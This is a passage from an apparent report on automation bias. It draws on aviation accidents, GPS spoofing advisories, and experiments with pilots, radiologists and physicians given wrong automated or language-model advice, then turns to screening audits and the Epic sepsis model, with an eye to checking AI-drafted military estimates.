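The crews may still have used the reference in part. Most pilots held the usual cruise attitude or descended, which roughly matches the procedure, and some in the wider set said they had dealt with nose angle and thrust first. The study shows that crews rarely carried out the formal check, and that they came to no harm without it in these short events.

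Seven crews re-engaged an autopilot during the event. In two of those cases, two speed readings agreed although a shared cause had made both wrong. Such an error can mislead both the crew and the autopilot. The BEA warned that an autopilot using a false low speed could move the controls in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed.

The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13 cases. The BEA attributed every warning to turbulence, which had briefly brought the wing close to the warning threshold. Five crews descended after a warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. But many pilots in the wider set of cases thought the warning was inconsistent with the rest of the situation. It was probably their most useful independent source, since it relies mainly on separate sensors, although the computers also use speed to set its threshold. Pilots had little reason to trust it, because most had rarely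 heard it in flight and brief warnings in turbulence usually passed without harm.

### What the three pilots had practised

All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in an A330 simulator. The captain did so in March 2008, the monitoring copilot in December 2008 and the pilot flying in February 2009, four months before the accident.

The exercise took place during the climb just after take-off from Rio. All three air-data systems gave the same false information, so the aircraft's computers detected no disagreement and raised no alarm. The crew had to notice that the displayed speed did not fit the nose angle and thrust, and then fly by pitch and thrust through climb, level flight, descent and approach, all below 10,000 feet.

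This failure was hard to detect because the instruments agreed, and pilots could tell they were wrong only by reasoning from physics. In the failure over the Atlantic, the probes iced up at slightly different moments and the computers detected it. The copilots faced a disconnected autopilot, a warning tone that sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and a changing list of messages, none of which named airspeed as the cause. The airline's briefing booklet had also told pilots that, except in unusual cases, the A330 would display a message about faulty air data. The BEA thought the difference between the symptoms in training and those in flight might explain why the crew did not connect the lost speed readings with the procedure.

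Air France and Airbus had chosen to rehearse the take-off phase because they could not rehearse every phase and considered errors near the ground the most dangerous. Air France's rules called for the memorised steps when false speeds "dangerously affected" the flight. The BEA observed that pilots generally associated this condition with the risk of hitting the ground, and that training at low altitude may have strengthened the association.

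Simulator training also involved little surprise. Air France pilots told the investigators that they expected to have to apply the procedure during the exercise, and Airbus and Air France managers said that trainees soon learn which scenarios are coming. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in sessions where they knew the warning was about to sound.

One crew can't show whether the exercise helped, since there is no similar crew that went without it for comparison. But the accident suggests that skill at using a reference may not transfer to a failure that looks different, even when the reference is the same. Staff training could have this weakness too, if the mistakes instructors plant in a draft all look alike.

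### XL Airways 888T

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, was making a check flight off the French Mediterranean coast before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. According to the BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed still for the rest of the flight. The crew did not know that the sensors had frozen, whereas the crew of Air France 447 knew at once that something was wrong when ice blocked every speed probe.

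The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, published a detailed account based on the French final report. Three days before the accident, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering the sensors, and the water that got in later froze. Two of the three vanes stuck, at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, both normal for cruise. Because these readings were so close, a rule of trusting any two of the three sensors that agree would have favoured the frozen pair over the one that worked.

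The pilots then set out to test the A320's protections, automatic functions that use these sensors to prevent a stall. In this test, a pilot slows the aircraft until the protections engage. Airbus's manual requires a height of at least 10,000 feet and a briefing beforehand on the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight and configuration. Those speeds were an independent reference because a crew could get them without the vanes. If the aircraft reached the minimum speed and the protections had not engaged, the crew could stop the test.

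This crew discussed the procedure but did not review the limits, and they began the test at about 4,000 feet. An air traffic controller had earlier refused them permission to manoeuvre, so they were improvising. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot advised him to keep pulling back until the protection came on, which meant they were relying on the function they were testing to end the test.

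The protections never engaged, and speed fell from 167 knots to 99 before the working third sensor set off a stall warning. The captain applied full power and tried to lower the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the tailplane fully nose-up, and he did not reset it by hand. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning, and all seven people on board died. The captain had more than 12,000 flying hours, so a lack of flying experience doesn't explain the accident, but neither he nor the copilot was trained for check flights.

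### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground with radio waves. The left one read minus eight feet, but the right one was correct, so the crew should have been in a much better position than if they had only the faulty one.

According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010), the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left system detected its own fault. The left system did not detect the fault, so the autothrottle went into a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown and cut thrust to idle. The autopilot was using the right altimeter and kept the aircraft on the correct path by raising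 the nose as the speed dropped.

The captain's display showed a height of minus eight feet, while the first officer's showed the true height. Comparing them would have revealed a fault but not its consequence. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the crew could not have known which reading the autothrottle was using, because neither their flight manuals nor their training covered it. Since 2004, a guide used before departure had warned crews not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing if a radio altimeter was out of order. The Board thought that Boeing should have told pilots about this warning directly.

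The pilots could read the airspeed without any of this knowledge. They had selected 144 knots, and the speed fell below that at 750 feet. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. The display also showed that the nose was much too high. Three pilots were in the cockpit, one of them specifically to observe, and none reacted until the stall warning at 460 feet. The first officer then pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled them back. Nine seconds after the warning began, one of the pilots applied full thrust, too late to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

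Part of the explanation is that the crew were still working through the landing checklist, which Turkish Airlines required them to finish by 1,000 feet in such poor visibility or else abandon the approach. Cross-checks compete with other work, and here that work was running late. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) classed the accident as an automation surprise, meaning that the automation did something the crew did not expect, and also examined what training had taught pilots about the system.

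After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing whether the rule about faulty altimeters should also apply in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist for abnormal situations has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify through an alert, and this fault had none. The Air France crew did get alerts, but none identified airspeed as the problem. Checklists that depend on alerts are little help with an AI-drafted enemy estimate, because no alert would appear if its prediction were wrong.

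### Successful checks leave few records

These three accidents cannot show how often pilots fail to cross-check. Suppose 1,000 crews have a faulty instrument, and 950 of them compare it with another and fly on safely. Of the 50 who do not, 48 are lucky and two crash. Investigators write two reports, and both describe a crew that did not check. If 500 crews had failed to check, there would probably be more reports, but each would describe much the same failure.

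The study of 13 airspeed failures is better in this respect, since all of those flights landed safely. It still depended on crew reports, recorded data and airlines willing to share them, and the BEA left out several other known events for lack of information. One was a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, for which it had no crew report. At least two probes iced over at 36,000 feet, and both pilots pulled the nose up, much as the Air France pilot did six years later, until it reached 13 degrees. But they pushed it down strongly when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The main study therefore excluded the flight most like the accident, which was also an example of a crew acting on the warning.

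Hindsight is another difficulty, because investigators know which instrument was wrong and readers of their report see the decisive reading picked out from dozens of others. Dekker discussed hindsight before analysing the Turkish Airlines crew's actions. Simulator experiments on automation bias avoid the problem of counting, because the experimenter knows how many people faced the fault.

### False satellite signals

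Ice and rinse water made several sensors give wrong readings by accident, but since 2022 airline crews have increasingly encountered false signals transmitted on purpose. Satellite navigation receivers, such as GPS receivers, calculate position and time from faint radio signals. *Jamming* drowns out these signals, while *spoofing* replaces them with counterfeits, so that the receiver computes a false position or time. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 people from across the industry, put spoofing at about 1,500 flights a day, up from 300 earlier that year. It found no direct attack on a civilian aircraft. With few exceptions, the spoofing came from states involved in regional conflicts.

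One false satellite signal can affect many cockpit systems. The July 2026 revision of *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, from the European Union's aviation regulator (EASA), lists the map position, the calculated wind and ground speed, the clock, the fuel computation and the terrain warning system among those at risk. The position that an aircraft broadcasts to controllers and other aircraft can also be wrong. A crew may therefore see the map, ground speed and terrain display agree because they all depend on the same receiver, and a controller who confirms the position may be looking at the aircraft's own broadcast.

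Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming because the systems keep working, and crews have no alert to distinguish the two. OPSGROUP also warned that a receiver can look normal after the aircraft leaves the affected area but still hold false data. OPSGROUP considered the effect on terrain warnings the greatest danger. Some crews have received false orders to pull up while cruising far above the ground, and EASA reports that a few climbed rapidly without coordinating with controllers. Repeated false warnings may make crews slow to obey a real one.

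EASA advises crews near affected areas to check the aircraft's position against sources that do not use satellites, such as ground beacons. It also advises them to compare satellite time with another clock and monitor the navigation system's estimate of its uncertainty. The beacon is the strongest of these checks, since a receiver might report low uncertainty for a false position. A crew that suspects its clock is wrong can ask the controller for the time, though EASA notes that some ground systems also take their time from satellites.

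Airlines may fly with certain equipment out of order if another system can do its job. The backup protects against ordinary breakdowns, but spoofing can disable both systems at once if both use satellite signals. EASA therefore recommends that airlines make sure, before flying into an affected area, that any system standing in for a broken one does not rely on those signals. It allows an exception for a single flight to a place where engineers can repair the equipment.

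These recommendations are not mandatory, and they depend on other people keeping the references in service. EASA asks national authorities to keep ground beacons running and asks controllers to be ready to guide aircraft by radar or another independent system. It also asks airlines to look for spoofing in their routinely collected flight data, which would cover many flights that ended normally. The data might show that a receiver was wrong, but not necessarily whether a pilot had checked it.

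EASA recommends planning the whole route with procedures that do not need satellites where possible, but says this may not be possible in oceanic and remote airspace. Over an ocean, a crew may have no beacon in range and no radar coverage.

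## Experiments in which the correct information was available

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can give every participant the same wrong advice, keep the correct information available, and count how many people use that information. The best-known of these experiments used flight simulations in the 1990s. Later experiments tested engineering students, radiologists and, most recently, physicians who consult language models.

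### Early experiments with pilots and students

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had pilots deal with an engine fire in a simulator. Some used an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Even 25% is a high rate for such a dangerous mistake, so the situation was probably confusing in itself. The figures cover only shutdowns, so they don't show how many pilots looked at the engine instruments first.

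*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with a simpler task that left less room for confusion. Skitka published the experiment with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Each of 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, and pressed a button whenever an aircraft symbol passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. For half of the students, a monitoring aid on the same screen announced the events and told them what to press, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

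Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

On average, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, below the actual rate of 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The aid was still useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

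Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The second member of each pair watched the same screen while doing multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, probably because a reminder that appears every time doesn't show which instruction is wrong. Students taught that they *must* verify still followed an average of 3.3 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those taught only that they *could*. This difference may be due to chance. Students who were also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.6. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

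Professional pilots made such errors too. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two others in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to remember cues they would have expected but the simulator had not shown. Surveys in which pilots describe their own cross-checking, such as Bhana's, may therefore overstate how thorough it is.

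Later experiments compared aids that describe a problem with aids that also recommend a response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid that showed whether ice had formed on the wing or on the tailplane. For some pilots it also recommended a response. Both versions improved decisions when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The version that recommended a response did more harm in these cases. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found much the same with simulated military command decisions.

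Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes a study in which Stephen Casner of NASA put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and made the airspeed, altitude or heading indicator fail. Most noticed that something was wrong but were poor at working out what. The copilots of Air France 447 had a similar problem, though they noticed the false speeds within seconds.

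These experiments are 12 to 34 years old, and most of their aids were simple programs that announced an event or recommended a step. The percentages are a poor guide for present cockpits and an even worse one for modern AI, but more recent work has found the same basic pattern.

### Three ways in which a cross-check fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment that distinguished people who ignored the gauges and answered wrongly from those who read the gauges but believed the aid anyway. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm came on and the student had to find the fault and order the right repair. Three quarters of the students had an aid that named the fault. To check its diagnosis, they had to click on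 a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which showed the reading for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every check.

The students had practised for several hours and knew that the aid could be wrong. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without it identified the same fault correctly.

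Seven of the 18 students had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all and still ordered the wrong repair, although the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had kept to their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in.

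They tested this idea with another 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, and each had failed in one of three ways:

- *Not looking.* Six students had not opened all the necessary readings.
- *Looking without taking in.* Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the real flow was much lower.
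- *Discounting.* One student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Four people are not many, but pilots have made the same mistake. In a 2007 simulator study cited by Manzey and colleagues, pilots looked at the display that shows the automation's mode and still got the mode wrong.

Blame is also harder to assign when people look at information without taking it in. Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people don't consult evidence they could easily reach, and a strong form, in which they know the evidence and defer to the machine. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with giving up one's own judgment. A student who opened every reading and misread them fits neither description well, and in a disciplinary hearing the computer's log would show that this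 student had done everything required.

Skitka had tested for discounting by describing a conflict on paper. Seventy students read that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. They then made 18 choices, each with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they favoured neither source and usually followed whichever was more reliable. A second group of 69 also showed no overall preference in a similar problem about a car. Skitka inferred that the people who followed the wrong instructions in the earlier experiments had not checked the gauges. Manzey's results suggest that some may have checked them without taking in what they saw. That could hardly have happened on paper, because the text stated what the gauges showed.

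### Radiologists with the image in front of them

Reading a mammogram takes years of training, unlike reading a flow meter. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

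| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated the images without suggestions, so part of the drop may be the loss of help that the radiologists had received on the other images. The nearly equal scores in the middle column support this, because one would expect very experienced readers to do clearly better than beginners if the suggestions weren't helping. The right-hand column is still alarming, because very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right even with the image in front of them.

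Automation bias appeared milder in a study with real software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) and once without it. The researchers chose the scans so that the program made at least one false mark on half of them.

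At the places with false marks, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up scan 9 times without the program and 21 times with it. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program. Each group was tiny, but these readers may also have had an easier check than Dratsch's, because a mark points to one spot on an artery, which an expert can recognise as a harmless loop, whereas a rating sums up the whole image.

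The program also helped readers, who detected 97% of the real aneurysms with it instead of 88% and took 136 seconds per scan on average instead of 179. Two readers said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a mark even if they doubted it. This is also a form of discounting, but it comes more from fear of a lawsuit than from trust in the software.

Software can also mislead by failing to mark an abnormality. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader detected 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that a missing mark affected both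 how they searched the image and what they concluded. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), software marks also changed how long radiologists looked and how much of the lungs their eyes covered.

### Physicians and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well doctors resist a wrong diagnosis when a language model gives it in fluent prose, with reasons. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical resources, but for half of the physicians the researchers had planted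 serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

Independent physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect on the cases that contained errors. If the three sound recommendations were equally useful to both groups, the whole difference came from the other three cases, where the loss would be about 23 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger still.

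The 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent the harm. They may still have helped, but all 44 physicians had taken the training, so the trial could not compare them with untrained physicians.

Of the clinical experiments, this one most resembles the situation of an officer with an AI-drafted enemy estimate. The physician and the model worked from the same written case, and the physician had to decide whether the model had reasoned well. The important difference is that the case contained enough information for experts to agree on an answer.

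Doctors also follow bad advice from people. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar degree in both cases. A colleague's draft might therefore mislead an officer just as easily, although the colleague can answer questions about it.

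Physicians can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues proposed that some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

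In a follow-up trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the uncertainty range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Unlike Skitka's constant reminder to verify, the traffic light varied from case to case, so physicians could see which recommendations deserved a closer look.

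The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's text, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to share them. If ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself, models trained on much the same material might have made them too, and the light would then have been green despite the errors.

### The effort of verification

People check less when checking takes more work. In Manzey's first experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when confirming a diagnosis took two, and 93.1% when it took three or four. The hardest faults also required them to change a setting and watch what happened, and they completed 91.1% of the steps for these faults. Students whose aid would carry out the repair skipped the most steps on these faults. The decline is small, but these were paid volunteers in a laboratory who had just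 learned to check every diagnosis.

Some of the reduction in checking was sensible. Over the session, students stopped opening readings that were merely useful but kept opening most of those they needed. Someone who only counted checks would have thought they were becoming careless.

*Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, examined the difficulty of checking automated advice. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed automation bias on divided attention, since pilots and control-room operators do several things at once. According to a summary by Jovchevski and colleagues, the review found the bias even in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in images or interpreting a heart trace with a computer's help. Giving an officer a quiet room and no other tasks may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

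In prescribing, a warning is easier to check than the absence of one. If a program warns a doctor that two of a patient's drugs interact dangerously, the doctor can look up that pair in a drug reference. If the program gives no warning and the patient takes eight drugs, the doctor would have to look up 28 pairs to be sure that it had missed nothing. The same difference may help explain why, in Skitka's experiment, explaining the two kinds of error to students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A student could catch a wrong instruction by looking at one gauge when the aid gave it, but had to keep watching all the gauges to catch an event the aid didn't announce.

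Sánchez suggests that the form of the answer matters for a similar reason. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that part of the image. Checking a diagnosis written in prose takes much the same reasoning as making it, so the doctor saves much time only by not checking properly. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, and no trial has tested it directly. If it is right, an AI-drafted enemy estimate would be hard to check for the same reason as the diagnosis. An officer can quickly check whether a cited report mentions a bridge, but has to work through all the reports again to check the conclusion about the enemy's intentions.

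### Which failures a better reference would cure

A more accurate reference does little for people who don't look at it. In Skitka's experiment, the gauges were always right and the students knew it, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. It would probably help more to make the reference quicker to consult, or to signal disagreements automatically, as an airliner's computers do when its airspeed readings diverge. An automatic signal requires software that can compare the two sources, which is easy for two speeds but much harder for a written report and a written prediction.

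Accurate data doesn't help people who look at it without taking it in, either. The nitrogen reading was correct, but three students misremembered it. They might have done better if they had written it down before seeing the diagnosis. Sánchez similarly recommends that clinicians form their own list of possible diagnoses before consulting the AI, but the effect on accuracy is untested. Kim's radiologists looked at the software's marks first because the researchers had asked them to.

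A better reference can prevent discounting, provided that people know it is better. In Skitka's written scenarios, students chose the more reliable source when they knew how reliable each one was. A tissue sample would greatly help a radiologist who is unsure whether to trust the software's opinion of a faint shadow. A definite negative result might also reassure a radiologist who orders a scan for fear of a lawsuit, but getting one may require a test that the patient didn't need.

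Only one of Manzey's 11 students discounted the readings, but discounting is probably more common in a clinic. The students' readings had one clear meaning, while a mammogram can leave even an expert unsure, which gives them some reason to defer to advice. For an inexperienced radiologist, even a sound image may be a weak check on that advice.

Much of this also applies to a staff officer who checks a draft against its source reports. Software could show the relevant report beside each sentence, which would help an officer who might not otherwise look at it. It could also highlight a contradicting date or place, which would help an officer who reads the report but misses the contradiction. Neither feature would show whether the report itself was false.

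### Planted errors and real error rates

Experimenters plant many errors because they need enough wrong answers to count. In Dratsch's study, the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the 40 test images, and in Qazi's, half of the recommendations given to the second group contained errors. Software in everyday use is usually right far more often, so it would do less total harm.

Dratsch's figures for very experienced readers suggest how much smaller the loss of accuracy would be if wrong suggestions were rarer. Such readers would rate about 71% of all images correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and about 80.5% if 5% were wrong. The second figure is less than two percentage points below the 82.3% they reached when the suggestion was right. This calculation assumes that a wrong suggestion is just as persuasive when it is rare. It may be more persuasive, since a reader who has seen 200 correct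 suggestions has less reason to doubt the next one.

Manzey's second experiment tested part of this assumption. The aid gave some students a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and others after 20. The longer run of success did not make students significantly more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis, which is mild evidence against the idea, mentioned by Pfaff, that people watch a system less closely the more often it is right. Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis (4.5%, compared with 20.4% of those who had not), which is an argument for planting errors in training. Those who had seen an early failure gradually regained some trust in the aid, but they kept checking almost everything.

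An experiment of a few hours can't show whether that caution would survive months of reliable service. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work and add that such effects develop over months and years in real jobs. Their participants were also students, though engineering students resemble the people who operate such systems more than most undergraduates do.

The size of the effect also varies widely between similar experiments. In two earlier studies with nearly the same simulated life-support system, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. In Manzey's own two experiments, the rates were 43% and, among students who had not seen the aid fail, 20%. Because the rate varies this much on one laboratory's task, 45.5% and 73.3% are not reliable estimates for any particular hospital.

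No patient's care depended on Dratsch's 50 mammograms or Qazi's six written cases. In practice, a doctor might look harder at a scan because it belongs to a real patient, or less hard because it is the sixtieth that day.

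## Records of what happened later: patients and intelligence forecasts

Unlike experiments with planted errors, hospital records can show how often real readings were wrong, but only if someone finds out what happened to the patients. Breast screening programmes do this more thoroughly than most of medicine because they follow women whose mammograms looked normal as well as those they called back. Some intelligence services have also checked their forecasts against later events.

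### How screening programmes audit their readings

A woman with a suspicious mammogram returns for more images and, if those look suspicious too, a biopsy. The pathologist's result shows within weeks whether the radiologist was right to recall her. A woman with a normal mammogram has no biopsy, so the only test of that reading is whether cancer appears later. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a normal result and before the next scheduled screening.

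American law concentrates on the women who were recalled. Under the rules in the eCFR, the online edition of U.S. federal regulations, every mammography facility must compare its positive readings with the pathology results. At least once a year, it must calculate three figures for each radiologist and for the facility as a whole: the share of women with positive mammograms who turned out to have cancer, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and the recall rate. None of these figures counts missed cancers. The facility has to review former patients' earlier mammograms only when their breast cancers "become known to the facility", so a woman who moves away and is diagnosed elsewhere may never enter the audit.

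England has a single national programme, which invites women every three years and looks for interval cancers. Its guidance, *Breast screening* (updated November 2024), requires at least two reviewers to examine the old mammograms independently. They record anything suspicious before seeing the images taken at diagnosis, then check whether it was in the same place as the tumour. This order limits hindsight, though the reviewers still know that every woman whose mammograms they examine developed cancer.

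For every 1,000 women screened in England, about nine have a cancer found at screening and about three have an interval cancer. In roughly 80% of the interval cancers, the earlier mammogram shows nothing. In 13% it shows signs so faint that most readers would have missed them, and in 7% most readers would have seen the cancer. That last group is about one woman in 5,000 screened. If all the reviewers agree that a cancer was obvious, the service has to record a safety incident and follow the duty of candour, a legal obligation to be open with patients when care goes wrong.

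### Why checking only the positives misleads

Suppose an AI system reads mammograms from 1,000 women and flags 50, and biopsies confirm cancer in 30 of them. Based on these known cancers alone, the AI's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it finds, is 100%, but nobody has checked the other 950 women. Follow-up over the next few years finds cancer in 10 of them, so the AI found 30 of 40 cancers, and its sensitivity is 75%.

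| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 940 | 950 |

Statisticians call this *partial verification*, because only some patients have the definitive test and the AI's answer determines which ones. The share of flagged women who have cancer is still 60%, since it depends only on the top row. Incomplete follow-up only partly corrects the problem. If the hospital loses touch with half of the 950 and learns of only five missed cancers, sensitivity appears to be 30 out of 35, or 86%.

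The 75% can also understate how well the AI reads images. If English proportions applied, eight of the 10 later cancers would have been invisible on the original mammograms, and the AI would have found 30 of the 32 visible cancers, or 94%. The 75% is still the better measure of how well screening protects women.

Partial verification can also distort a comparison between a person and a machine. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of past mammograms from several centres, included 1,479 cancers found at screening and 562 interval cancers. The first radiologist to read each mammogram flagged 85.3% of the cancers found at screening, and the AI, at one of its two settings, flagged 78.6%. This comparison was biased towards the radiologists, because a cancer entered the group only if human readers had found it. Among the interval cancers, the AI flagged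 24.7% and the first radiologist 6.9%. Across both groups, each flagged 1,301 of the 2,041 cancers.

Flagging an old mammogram doesn't prove that the AI would have helped the woman, since nobody recalled her and further tests might have found nothing. Estimates of how many interval cancers AI could catch range from about 5% to 78% in a 2026 review reported in HospiMedica's *AI Tools Show Potential to Detect Subtle Signs of Interval Breast Cancer*. A stronger test is to use the AI on some women and not on others, then compare what happens to the two groups.

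*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. Half of them, chosen at random, had standard screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram. For the others, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram and helped them detect cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or about 82 and 93 women. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly. The two groups had the same rate of false alarms.

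Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and the AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers. The percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the standard group. If all 80 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of them probably grew slowly and would have caused symptoms years later or never. Finding a slow cancer early may help the woman or may lead to treatment she didn't need, and two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell which. The trial measured radiologists and AI together, so it doesn't show how often a radiologist caught the AI's mistakes.

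### The Epic sepsis model

No test confirms sepsis the way a biopsy can confirm cancer. Whether a patient's record shows sepsis depends partly on what the doctors suspected and which tests and drugs they ordered, so the record is a less independent check on a prediction than a biopsy result.

Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, built a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

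HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the model raised an alert for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not already received timely antibiotics from their doctors. When the model raised an alert, the patient had sepsis 12% of the time.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model with billing records and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that the model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, when they recognised it. Such a model could score well by detecting signs that a doctor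 was already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded risk scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

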